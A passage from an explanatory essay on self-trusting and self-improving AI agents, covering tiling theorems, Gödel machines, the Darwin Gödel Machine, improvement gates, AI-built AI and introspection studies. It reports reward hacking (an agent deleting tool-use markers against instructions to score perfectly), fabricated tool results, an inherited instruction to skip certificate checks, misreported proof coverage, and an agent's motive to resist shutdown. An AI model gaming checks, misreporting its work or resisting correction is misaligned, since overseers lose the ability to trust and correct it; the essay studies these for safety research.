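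Demski and colleagues would like an agent to learn from the results of its own calculations unless it has a good reason not to. This would make a terrible prior less harmful, but they don't yet know how to achieve it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) describes a related proposal, in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

### Turning a day's thinking into an observation

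UDT needs a list of possible observations, because a policy responds to observations. But an agent that thinks for another hour may change its mind without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, which for a logical inductor is the day's price list.

But on any day, an inductor has priced only finitely many sentences. The sentence "tomorrow's price list will be L" must contain all of L, so it is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. The inductor therefore has no meaningful probability for the observations that its policy is supposed to respond to.

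In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy called Bayesian logical induction. It leaves the prices of ordinary "small" sentences alone, apart from some rounding that keeps the number of possible price lists finite, and adds rules for "large" sentences about future price lists. Let L(A) be the price that list L gives to a sentence A. If the inductor learns that tomorrow's list will be L, its probability for A must become L(A). Today's price must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

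Prₙ(A) = Σ Prₙ(tomorrow's list is L) · L(A).

Suppose the inductor gives A a probability of 0.6 today and predicts that tomorrow's probability will be either 0.8 or 0.5. It must give these outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, because 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the probability of A then rises to 0.8, the change is an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list of probabilities. The result of a day's thinking can therefore be treated as an observation, and a policy can specify a response to it.

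These rules still allow an inductor to hold strange beliefs, such as certainty that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average would be correct, but the inductor would have given probability 0 to every later change in price. This certainty would also conflict with its beliefs about small sentences, since a logical inductor learns from experience that its prices change. Demski and colleagues therefore regard Eisenstat's construction as incomplete.

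UDT 1.0 also has to estimate how good it would be to take a particular action in a particular belief state, which involves more large sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second, suggested by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes something about every case should believe it about each particular case, however long that case's description is. If the valve program believes that opening the valve at high pressure is always safe, it would then believe the same about each belief state in which it might open the valve.

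Nobody has proved a tiling theorem from these conditions. Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem either.

Demski has since turned to a simpler case. The current aim, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, is to model trust between two logical inductors that update on what they learn, one representing human intellectual progress and the other AI progress. Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes work on this model with Anson Berns and Anthropic's Claude, which wrote proofs in Lean. The model leaves out updatelessness, so its agents would refuse to pay Omega. It also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the belief that one's other self will press red.

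## Do today's AI systems run into these limits?

The valve program installs a new version of itself only after proving that the change is harmless. The AI systems in wide use today don't work this way. People, and increasingly the systems themselves, adopt a new version because it has done well on tests. Löb's theorem doesn't restrict tests, but tests have other limits, some of which also come from self-reference.

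### From proofs to tests

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a detailed design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine divides its time between an ordinary problem-solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that counts computing time as a cost. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof of a target theorem, which states that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. The rewrite may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

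If the code were left unchanged, the searcher could keep looking for something better. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they generally also need to be sound, as the valve program's axioms do.

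The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove that it's worth doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But it would seem to need a general reason to trust the rewrites that the faster searcher will find, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and dropped the proofs. Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary Python code around it, often called a scaffold, which gives the model its tools and instructions. Whether a new tool will help depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove that. So the system makes the change and measures the result:

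1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. It usually picks at random a task that the parent failed. A separate reasoning model reads the record of the failure and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and about 50 more if it does well enough.
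5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The gain persisted when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, with which the first agent scored 19.0% and the best agent 59.5%. These scores are low by current standards, since newer models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench.

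The system is less self-referential than its name suggests. It never changes the language model inside its agents, or the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new ones to keep. Zhang and colleagues argue that improvements still compound, because an agent that is better at coding should also be better at editing its own code. In their comparison runs, the best SWE-bench score was only 39% when the original agent made all the edits, and 23% when the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent.

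*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs and found little sign of this compounding. If an agent learns from the failure it is shown, its edit should repair that failure more often than its other failures. Across 145 edits, the child solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other tasks its parent had failed 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Better agents didn't make better edits, although agents that edited themselves produced working children more often than the original agent did.

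He then simulated the main run with the same selection rules, but with edits that on average had no effect on the score. The median best score was 51%, almost exactly the same as the real system's. Selection among random changes is therefore enough to explain the rise, so a rising score is poor evidence that a system understands its own faults. The failure records may still have been useful, because an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures would help equally with each of them.

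### Agents that game the test

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, regardless of why it does. Zhang and colleagues saw the consequence when they tried to use their system to fix a particular fault. Given very long inputs, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had never run them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in text written by the model, the model was imitating a tool call.

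One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. Against explicit instructions, it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, so the checking program had nothing to detect even though the model still invented tool calls. Another agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible.

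A fault that gets through can also pass to later versions of a system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own procedure for improving itself. Some benchmark tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had signed, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

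### Why a perfect test is impossible

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test for improvements can be perfect. Their test is a gate, a program that looks at the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and always either accepts or rejects q. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

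Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, comes close to ruling out such a gate. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Better than the current agent" is such a property when the score depends only on behaviour.

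Moser and colleagues also construct a replacement that defeats any given gate. In their construction, an agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that, given the input 0, uses its own code to run the gate on p and q. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q.

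1. Suppose the gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
2. Suppose the gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

This is the same trick used by a program that runs a predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. It also defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because the list can include a program that checks whether the gate selected it.

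Making the gate random doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips, calculate the chance that the gate accepts q, and accept q if that chance is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad replacement harder to find, but the replacement still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a program that is guaranteed to stop with an answer.

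A gate can easily be sound or complete, but not both. A gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound gate, like the one in a Gödel machine, accepts a replacement only with a proof that it is better, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Sometimes q is better than p because p runs forever without producing an answer. No calculation can confirm in general that p runs forever, and no sound set of axioms proves it in every case where it is true.

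Schmidhuber responded to Rice's theorem in 2003 by noting that it is about programs that may run for any length of time, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues agree that limits restore the guarantees. If a program scores 1 only when it produces the right output within T steps, and there are finitely many proposals, a gate can run every proposal for T steps and pick one that improves the score. The program q is harmless here because the gate takes more than T steps, so if q ran the gate inside itself, it would run out of time and score 0.

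The guarantee then applies only to the score with the time limit, which may move in the opposite direction from the true score. Suppose there are ten tasks and the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and gives a wrong answer to another:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
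|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After i updates, the test score is i and the true score is 10 − i. A gate that makes no mistakes about the test score accepts every update, even though each one makes the agent worse. This failure involves no self-reference or attempt to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers.

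This second result seems more relevant to existing systems than the impossibility theorem. Real gates have time limits, and the agent that deleted the markers didn't have to predict the checker's verdict or do the opposite. Neither result covers its method, because in the formal model a replacement can't interfere with the measurements. Engineers can prevent that kind of cheating by recording tool use outside the agent's code, but they would still have to find out whether the test measures what they want.

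### How much of its successor does AI now build?

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a fixed model, but leading laboratories now use AI to help build the next model itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Anthropic considers that estimate somewhat high too.

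The models do best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Another experiment studied a problem similar to that of trusting a successor. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly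 to full-sized models.

Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures measure progress between models, not whether models have better judgment than researchers, because the sample contains only cases in which the researcher went wrong.

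Outside evaluators have found a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, and METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

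METR has also estimated that AI may be roughly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

A doubling doesn't yet show that each round of self-improvement will speed up the next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three stages: better models do more research work, more research work speeds up research as a whole, and faster research produces better models. METR's estimate is strong evidence for the first stage, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the second. According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI intends to go much further and build a "true automated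 AI researcher" by March 2028 (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

No AI system yet approves its own successor in the way the valve program would have to. People at the companies make that decision. They test what a new model can do, try to provoke harmful behaviour in simulated situations, and consider how earlier models have behaved in use. This evidence supports a judgment that the model is probably safe, but it doesn't prove anything about untested situations.

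Smaller decisions are already closer to the valve program's. A copy of Claude reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, most of which Claude has written, before they take effect. Anthropic calculated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Relying on this reviewer is a practical form of self-trust, based on a track record instead of a soundness proof. The track record can justify that trust for familiar kinds of bugs, but it offers less protection against mistakes that Claude makes when writing code and also misses when reviewing it.

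### Can language models observe their own internal states?

A system that could report accurately on its own internal states might provide evidence that tests of its behaviour miss. Introspection here means access to those states that doesn't come from observing one's own outputs. Introspection is hard to establish in language models because they are trained on a great deal of text in which people describe their thoughts. A model that writes "I'm not sure" may be uncertain, or it may be repeating what people usually write after a similar question.

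One test for introspection is whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better on new cases, which suggests that it used information the second model lacked. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside others that suggest models have no such advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues compared what 21 models reported about pieces of text with the probabilities the models gave to that text. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In another study, models could work out the setting that controls how random their outputs are, but they did so equally well for a different model.

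In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal state so that he could compare the model's report about that state with a known fact. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by a particular word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word's concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

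Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey inserted it at the most favourable place and strength. The model missed the pattern when it was too weak and gave confused answers when it was too strong. When Lindsey inserted nothing, the model almost never claimed to notice anything. He also checked that insertion didn't just make the model more likely to say yes, by asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The model often reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own words.

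In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. This suggests that the model checks its earlier internal state when judging what it intended, and that someone who can alter that state can mislead it.

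Later work has found both more abilities and more limits. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which identified an internal space that models seem to use to monitor themselves and to reason in several steps before they write anything. Other researchers trained models to detect inserted patterns, but the patterns still influenced the models that detected them. A third group found that models can monitor only a small part of the variation in their activations.

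Some of these abilities could be useful for safety. Models trained to behave in a particular way, such as taking risks, can often describe this tendency even though no training example mentioned it. In a 2026 study, models trained into harmful behaviour rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings tracked their actual behaviour. But a deceptive model could misreport its tendencies, so self-reports would be least reliable in the cases where safety most depends on them. A system that correctly names an inserted thought one time in five is also very far from Smullyan's type 4 reasoner, who notices every belief she has.

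### Is there a threshold of introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that this weakness prevents language models from improving themselves without limit. They start from a question John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s, which is why machines usually build things simpler than themselves while living things produce offspring at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann thought each generation had to be simpler than the last unless the parent was above a critical level of complexity.

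He showed that a machine can be above this level by designing one that reproduces itself. It has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a tape with a description of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape and the constructor build a new machine from it, then gives the new machine the copy. Like a quine, the machine avoids an infinite regress by using its description once as instructions and once as data.

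Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace the constructor with a simulator. By Kleene's theorem, some program can simulate its own code for up to T steps. With one part added to score the result and another to change the code, the program can examine itself and output a revised version, which can do the same. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself only if it begins with this structure. They prove that a program with this structure can reach any other program through a finite series of changes. They also prove that any self-contained program able to direct itself to every possible program must contain a full description of itself and a way to carry it out.

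They argue that language models don't have this structure. A model's weights, the numbers learned during training, take up far more space than the text the model can read at once, and a single pass through the network can't carry out an open-ended simulation. As evidence that this matters, they cite systems that stopped improving after a few rounds of revising their own work, and models that failed to correct their errors without outside feedback.

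The theorem about full descriptions is much narrower than the conjecture. A system can keep getting better without being able to turn itself into every possible program. Natural selection is a clearer counterexample. Organisms carry a description of themselves and copy it, as von Neumann's machine does, but they don't simulate themselves to find out which changes would help. An analysis by He of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that selection can also raise AI agents' scores even when there is no evidence that the agents understand their failures. The machine's run was short and depended on an outside benchmark, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that improvement over many rounds isn't a sign of self-knowledge.

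The argument also uses "introspection" for two abilities. In the formal part it means simulating one's own program, while in Lindsey's experiments it means noticing an internal state without looking at one's outputs. An AI that works as a researcher could do the first without the second. If a laboratory gave it its weights file and enough computing power, it could run a copy of itself, watch what the copy did, and retrain it. The weights wouldn't have to fit into its context window. Whether an AI can do this depends on its research skill and the access people give it, which the introspection experiments don't measure.

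Even then, self-simulation would have a limit. A program needs more than T steps to simulate T steps of its own code, so the simulated copy can't finish the same simulation within those T steps. The program therefore can't learn its final decision this way. It can test earlier versions or copies on selected problems, as the laboratories already do.

Models that revised their own answers without outside feedback often made them worse, while systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improved when a benchmark showed which changes had worked. This suggests that self-correction was limited mainly by whether a system had a reliable measure of success. Even a model with perfect introspection might be wrong about whether a change was an improvement.

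### Which limits apply

Löb's theorem doesn't directly restrict a language model that isn't part of a proof system. It would apply if a laboratory required a formal proof of safety before releasing a model, and the approved model then released its own successors by the same rule. The results about machines that know their own code concern ideal knowers. Reinhardt's contradiction wouldn't arise for a language model that read its own weights, because the model doesn't know that everything it claims to know is true.

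The Vingean principle doesn't depend on proofs, so it applies fully to the laboratories. Anthropic's staff can't foresee what their next model will write, so they have to judge it by how it was trained and how it behaves on a sample of problems.

Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to any automatic gate that must judge behaviour without a time limit. Real gates avoid it by testing only part of what their designers care about, which leaves them vulnerable to the drift shown in the table. The deleted markers and the inherited certificate instruction are practical examples of this gap between test and goal, and neither required a system that could reason about itself.

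The procrastination paradox may also have a counterpart, though this is more speculative. A laboratory might release a model with known gaps in its testing because it expects the next model to be better at finding faults. If the laboratory reasons this way about every model, it never closes the gaps. Unlike the agent with the button, the people in charge can set a deadline for closing them.

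## What would a theory of self-referential agents have to deliver for alignment?

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems act as people would want, even once the systems are more capable than people. A theorem about self-trust helps only if it is relevant to someone's decision to rely on an AI or to change it. Demski and colleagues name four uses for such theorems, which differ in who must trust whom.

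Most of the research is motivated by the case of an AI that has to trust its own successors. If an AI would remove a safeguard given the chance, people are safe only while they can deny it that chance, and it might still persuade somebody else to remove the safeguard. Demski and colleagues therefore want to ensure that an AI has no motive to remove its safeguards, even if it supposedly can't edit its own code.

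The same theorems can test whether a decision theory is rational. A theory fails this strict test if it recommends switching to a different one, since it is then in some sense inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that you will leave the first. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them. But if you know about the game before the predictor acts, the theory recommends turning yourself into someone who will take only the second box, so it fails the test. Passing is weaker evidence of rationality, because an agent that is indifferent to everything also never wants to change itself.

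The alignment problem is the question of whether humans can trust an AI. If we built AI systems according to some proposal, would we later have reason to wish we had built them differently? Demski and colleagues think this may matter even more than an AI's trust in its successors.

An AI may also have to trust humans. Suppose an engineer arrives to shut down the valve program. A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, wouldn't try to stop the engineer or to provoke the shutdown. In the sense used for tiling, it trusts the engineer, because it doesn't want to interfere with the engineer's decision.

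This is hard to combine with stability, because an agent that merely preserves its goals may also defend them against the engineer. If the valve program values carrying on at 0.74 and a shutdown at 0.6, it has a reason to keep the engineer away, but if its designers raise the value of a shutdown to 0.8, it has a reason to provoke one. The program would have to treat the engineer's decision as good evidence about which outcome is better, and its successors would have to do the same.

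### Seven requirements

Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice on any of these uses. The uses suggest that the following seven properties are missing. An AI that improves itself over a long period needs the first four, and people who want to rely on real AI systems also need the other three.

- Equal successors: an agent can trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Otherwise each improvement would cost it some reasoning power.
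- Unlimited rewrites: trust doesn't run out after a certain number of changes, and small errors don't add up along the way.
- No procrastination: trust in a successor never leads an agent to put off a task forever.
- No prediction: an agent can trust a successor without working out its actions in advance.
- Bounded computation: a real computer can run the agent.
- Learning: the guarantee survives when the agent changes its beliefs in response to experience.
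- Trained networks: somebody can check whether the conditions of the guarantee hold for a neural network.

In the table, "partly" means an approach meets a requirement with a serious restriction, and a dash means it doesn't address the requirement. Every "yes" for a theorem depends on the theorem's assumptions.

| Approach | Equal successors | Unlimited rewrites | No procrastination | No prediction | Bounded computation | Learning | Trained networks |
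|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in ZFC, as in a Gödel machine | no | no | yes | no | partly | — | no |
| Finite chain of weaker theories | no | no | yes | yes | partly | — | no |
| Fallenstein's endless sequence | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | — | no |
| Parametric polymorphism | yes | yes | — | yes | partly | — | no |
| Weaver's assertibility | partly | yes | — | yes | partly | — | no |
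| Payor's provably good successors | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | — | no |
| Probabilistic reflection principle | no | — | no | — | no | — | no |
| Logical induction | partly | — | — | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Reflective oracles | partly | — | no | no | no | yes | no |
| UDT 1.0 that knows its own rule | yes | no | — | partly | no | no | no |
| Testing each new version | partly | no | — | yes | yes | yes | yes |

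The proof-based approaches are all rated "partly" on computation because a computer can check a proof quickly but may take impossibly long to find one. Their other weaknesses differ. ZFC can't supply the general argument for an equal successor, and the finite chain allows only a limited number of successors. Each theory in Fallenstein's endless sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, and the sequence covers only claims that a calculation could refute. Parametric polymorphism guarantees safety only for an unspecified number of steps, Weaver's agents act on assertibility instead of truth, and Payor's method lets each successor hand a task to the next forever.

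Probabilistic approaches do better on learning but worse on computation. No program can compute the function in the probabilistic reflection principle or a reflective oracle. Logical induction is computable, but its guarantees hold only in the limit and it doesn't choose actions. The theorem about UDT 1.0 covers choices, but it assumes that each modification can fix only one response and that the agent already expects its later choice to be as good as the best one available.

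*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last condition. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most some amount, no modification can look better than leaving itself alone by more than that amount. In the earlier example, the valve program valued its later choice at 0.705 instead of 0.74, so a modification could look better by at most 0.035. The paper also gives conditions under which the gap shrinks on average as the agent learns.

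Laboratories can test any network they can run, so testing meets the requirements that are hardest for the theorems. It has trouble with other requirements that many of the theorems meet, because a small risk at each step adds up over many steps, and good results on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how a network will do on unfamiliar ones.

None of the theorems applies to trained networks, and faster computers alone would not change that. The theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent is certain its later choice will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects. A neural network's designers know how they trained it and can read every number inside it, but nobody can state the rule by which it chooses. A theorem for networks would need assumptions about training or about features of a network that researchers can measure.

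Demski's current model of trust between logical inductors makes some progress towards this, because logical inductors learn. Demski takes a criterion for trust from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophical work on when to defer to someone else's opinion, and looks for kinds of AI that would meet it. According to *What comes with cheap math?*, the result is a scheme for outer alignment only. It addresses whether the designers have set the right goal, but not whether training produces a system that pursues it.

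### A stable agent can have bad goals

The theorem about UDT 1.0 doesn't restrict what the agent's utility function measures. An agent that wants to flood a town can satisfy all five assumptions, and so can one that wants to protect it. The theorem then implies that neither can gain anything by changing itself.

Suppose the valve program's designers made it value the plant's output but forgot the river downstream. When the pressure is high, it values opening the valve at 0.9 and keeping it shut at 0.2, although opening the valve would poison the river. An engineer notices and offers a modification that would force it to keep the valve shut. By fairness, the modification is worth only as much as the response it forces, 0.2. The program expects to do better by choosing for itself, so it declines. Its reasoning is correct, and the stability the designers wanted preserves their mistake.

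Demski and colleagues separate the two issues in a similar way. Theorems about an AI's trust in its successors help preserve desirable properties, while theorems about human trust in AI help work out which properties are desirable. A designer needs to know both, since good goals may not last without stability and preserving bad goals makes things worse.

An agent that drifts away from a bad goal has no particular reason to drift towards a good one, so making its goals unstable wouldn't solve the problem. But people can correct a mistaken agent more easily if it doesn't defend its goals. This suggests that willingness to accept correction is the property most worth preserving in an early system, because it is useful even if the designers got everything else wrong. It is also among the least understood properties. The existing tiling theorems concern agents that trust copies of themselves,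 and don't establish that an agent will accept correction.

### Does any of this matter for real AI systems?

An obvious objection is that modern AI systems don't reason by proof. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect a self-improving AI to use it whenever it wants to be very confident about a future version. This argument was more persuasive in 2014 than it is now. The source code of a neural network mostly describes how to multiply and add large tables of numbers. The network's behaviour depends on the values of those numbers, so a proof about the code alone would establish little about what the network will do.

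Their other, better answer is that they expect versions of the same problems to appear in systems that don't use proofs, as the procrastination paradox did when probabilities replaced proofs. But this doesn't show that the Löbian obstacle itself carries over, and Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because expected utility seems to offer a simpler route.

A different objection, from engineering, is that an AI could choose successors that are easy to verify and never need general trust in its own proofs. Programmers already verify complicated software, often by grouping its possible states into a few classes and checking every move from one class to another. This works if the AI understands its successor's design. But the successor will build another system, and after a million steps the design may rest on principles the first AI doesn't know. The first AI can't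 check that design, so it has to argue that each system in the chain will build only systems it has good reason to trust, which is the kind of argument Löb's theorem blocks.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how many successive versions we expect to be built without human approval. If people examine every new version, nobody has to trust the millionth one in advance. Designers could also keep the learning algorithm permanently unchanged and let only what it learns become more capable. That would avoid much of the difficulty, unless the trained system itself contained something that preferred a different algorithm, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

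### What can testing show?

Perhaps tests are enough. We come to trust aircraft, medicines and each other through tests, and we trust pilots without a proof that they are safe.

Suppose a new model passes all of 10,000 safety tests. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so the tests are good evidence that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. But if people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are small and people can undo them, but not if one of them could be a catastrophe.

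The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers can recognise a failure. Both assumptions become doubtful when the model is more capable than its testers. It may tell a test from real use and behave differently, and its work may contain faults that the testers can't see. Greater capability isn't always an obstacle. Deep Blue's programmers could count its wins without understanding its moves, because a chess game has a clear result within hours. But the result of a plan to reorganise a country's power grid may become clear only after it is too late to choose another.

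Defenders of the theoretical work use a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of informal judgment. In it, a woman who is a computer simulation of her brain tries to become much more intelligent through a billion small changes without losing her values. To keep the total risk below 1%, she would have to keep the average risk per change below about one in 100 billion. Testing a single change to that standard would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. Unless she had another source of confidence, such as proof, she would have to accept a large risk or give up most of the changes.

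The example is a good argument against relying on tests for a long series of unsupervised changes. It is a weaker argument against current practice, because laboratories make far fewer large changes and watch the results. The woman could also keep old copies of herself and go back to one if something went wrong, as long as the changed version still wanted to or somebody else could decide.

Theory could make tests more useful by showing what to measure. The theorem about UDT 1.0, for example, suggests measuring how accurately an agent predicts the quality of its own later choices, which is more specific than looking for good behaviour in general. Tests would still be needed to find out whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular system.

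### Are proofs too expensive, and could AI do the work?

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so it is a much weaker objection to say that proposals based on proofs take too much work. The objection was sensible until recently, when Kumar's team spent years on the infrastructure for a theorem about one simple agent.

Even if proofs were easy to produce, a laboratory would need a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything a new model might do before it could ask for a proof that the model is harmless. Fallenstein and Soares assumed that their agent had a definition of expected utility written in the language of set theory, but nobody has such a definition for the world outside a toy problem.

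Demski describes a related danger in *What comes with cheap math?*. Working mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, Demski asked for everything to be verified in Lean, but didn't read the proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Demski questioned the AI about whether the formal versions matched the claims, and several times found big gaps between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had checked. Demski couldn't say with confidence that the research went faster than it would have without AI.

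Even when the statement matches the claim, Lean can only check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If we assume that an agent never undervalues its later choices, we can easily prove that it has little reason to change itself, and Lean will accept the proof even if no such agent could exist. Demski warns that an impressive mathematical model is now weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought carefully about the subject, so the scarce resource is people's judgment about whether a model resembles reality.

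Demski says the point of the research is to understand when one agent can justifiably trust another. Even if AI progressed from proving theorems to solving the whole problem, including the choice of definitions, people would need some of that understanding to decide whether to accept its solution. An AI with bad goals could also produce a persuasive argument that it deserves trust, so people who couldn't evaluate the argument would have little reason to rely on it.

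Once a theorem is fixed, checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a simple verifier can supervise a clever suggester. This is less clearly true of a definition of trust, because a definition can leave out something important without containing any error that a verifier would detect, just as the valve program's designers forgot the river without noticing. It seems more realistic for AI to do most of the mathematics while people concentrate on the definitions and assumptions. Demski already works more or less this way, and reports that the human part is slow.

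### Why MIRI stopped leading this research

The objection with the greatest practical effect was that the research would take too long. It came from MIRI, the organisation that began the work.

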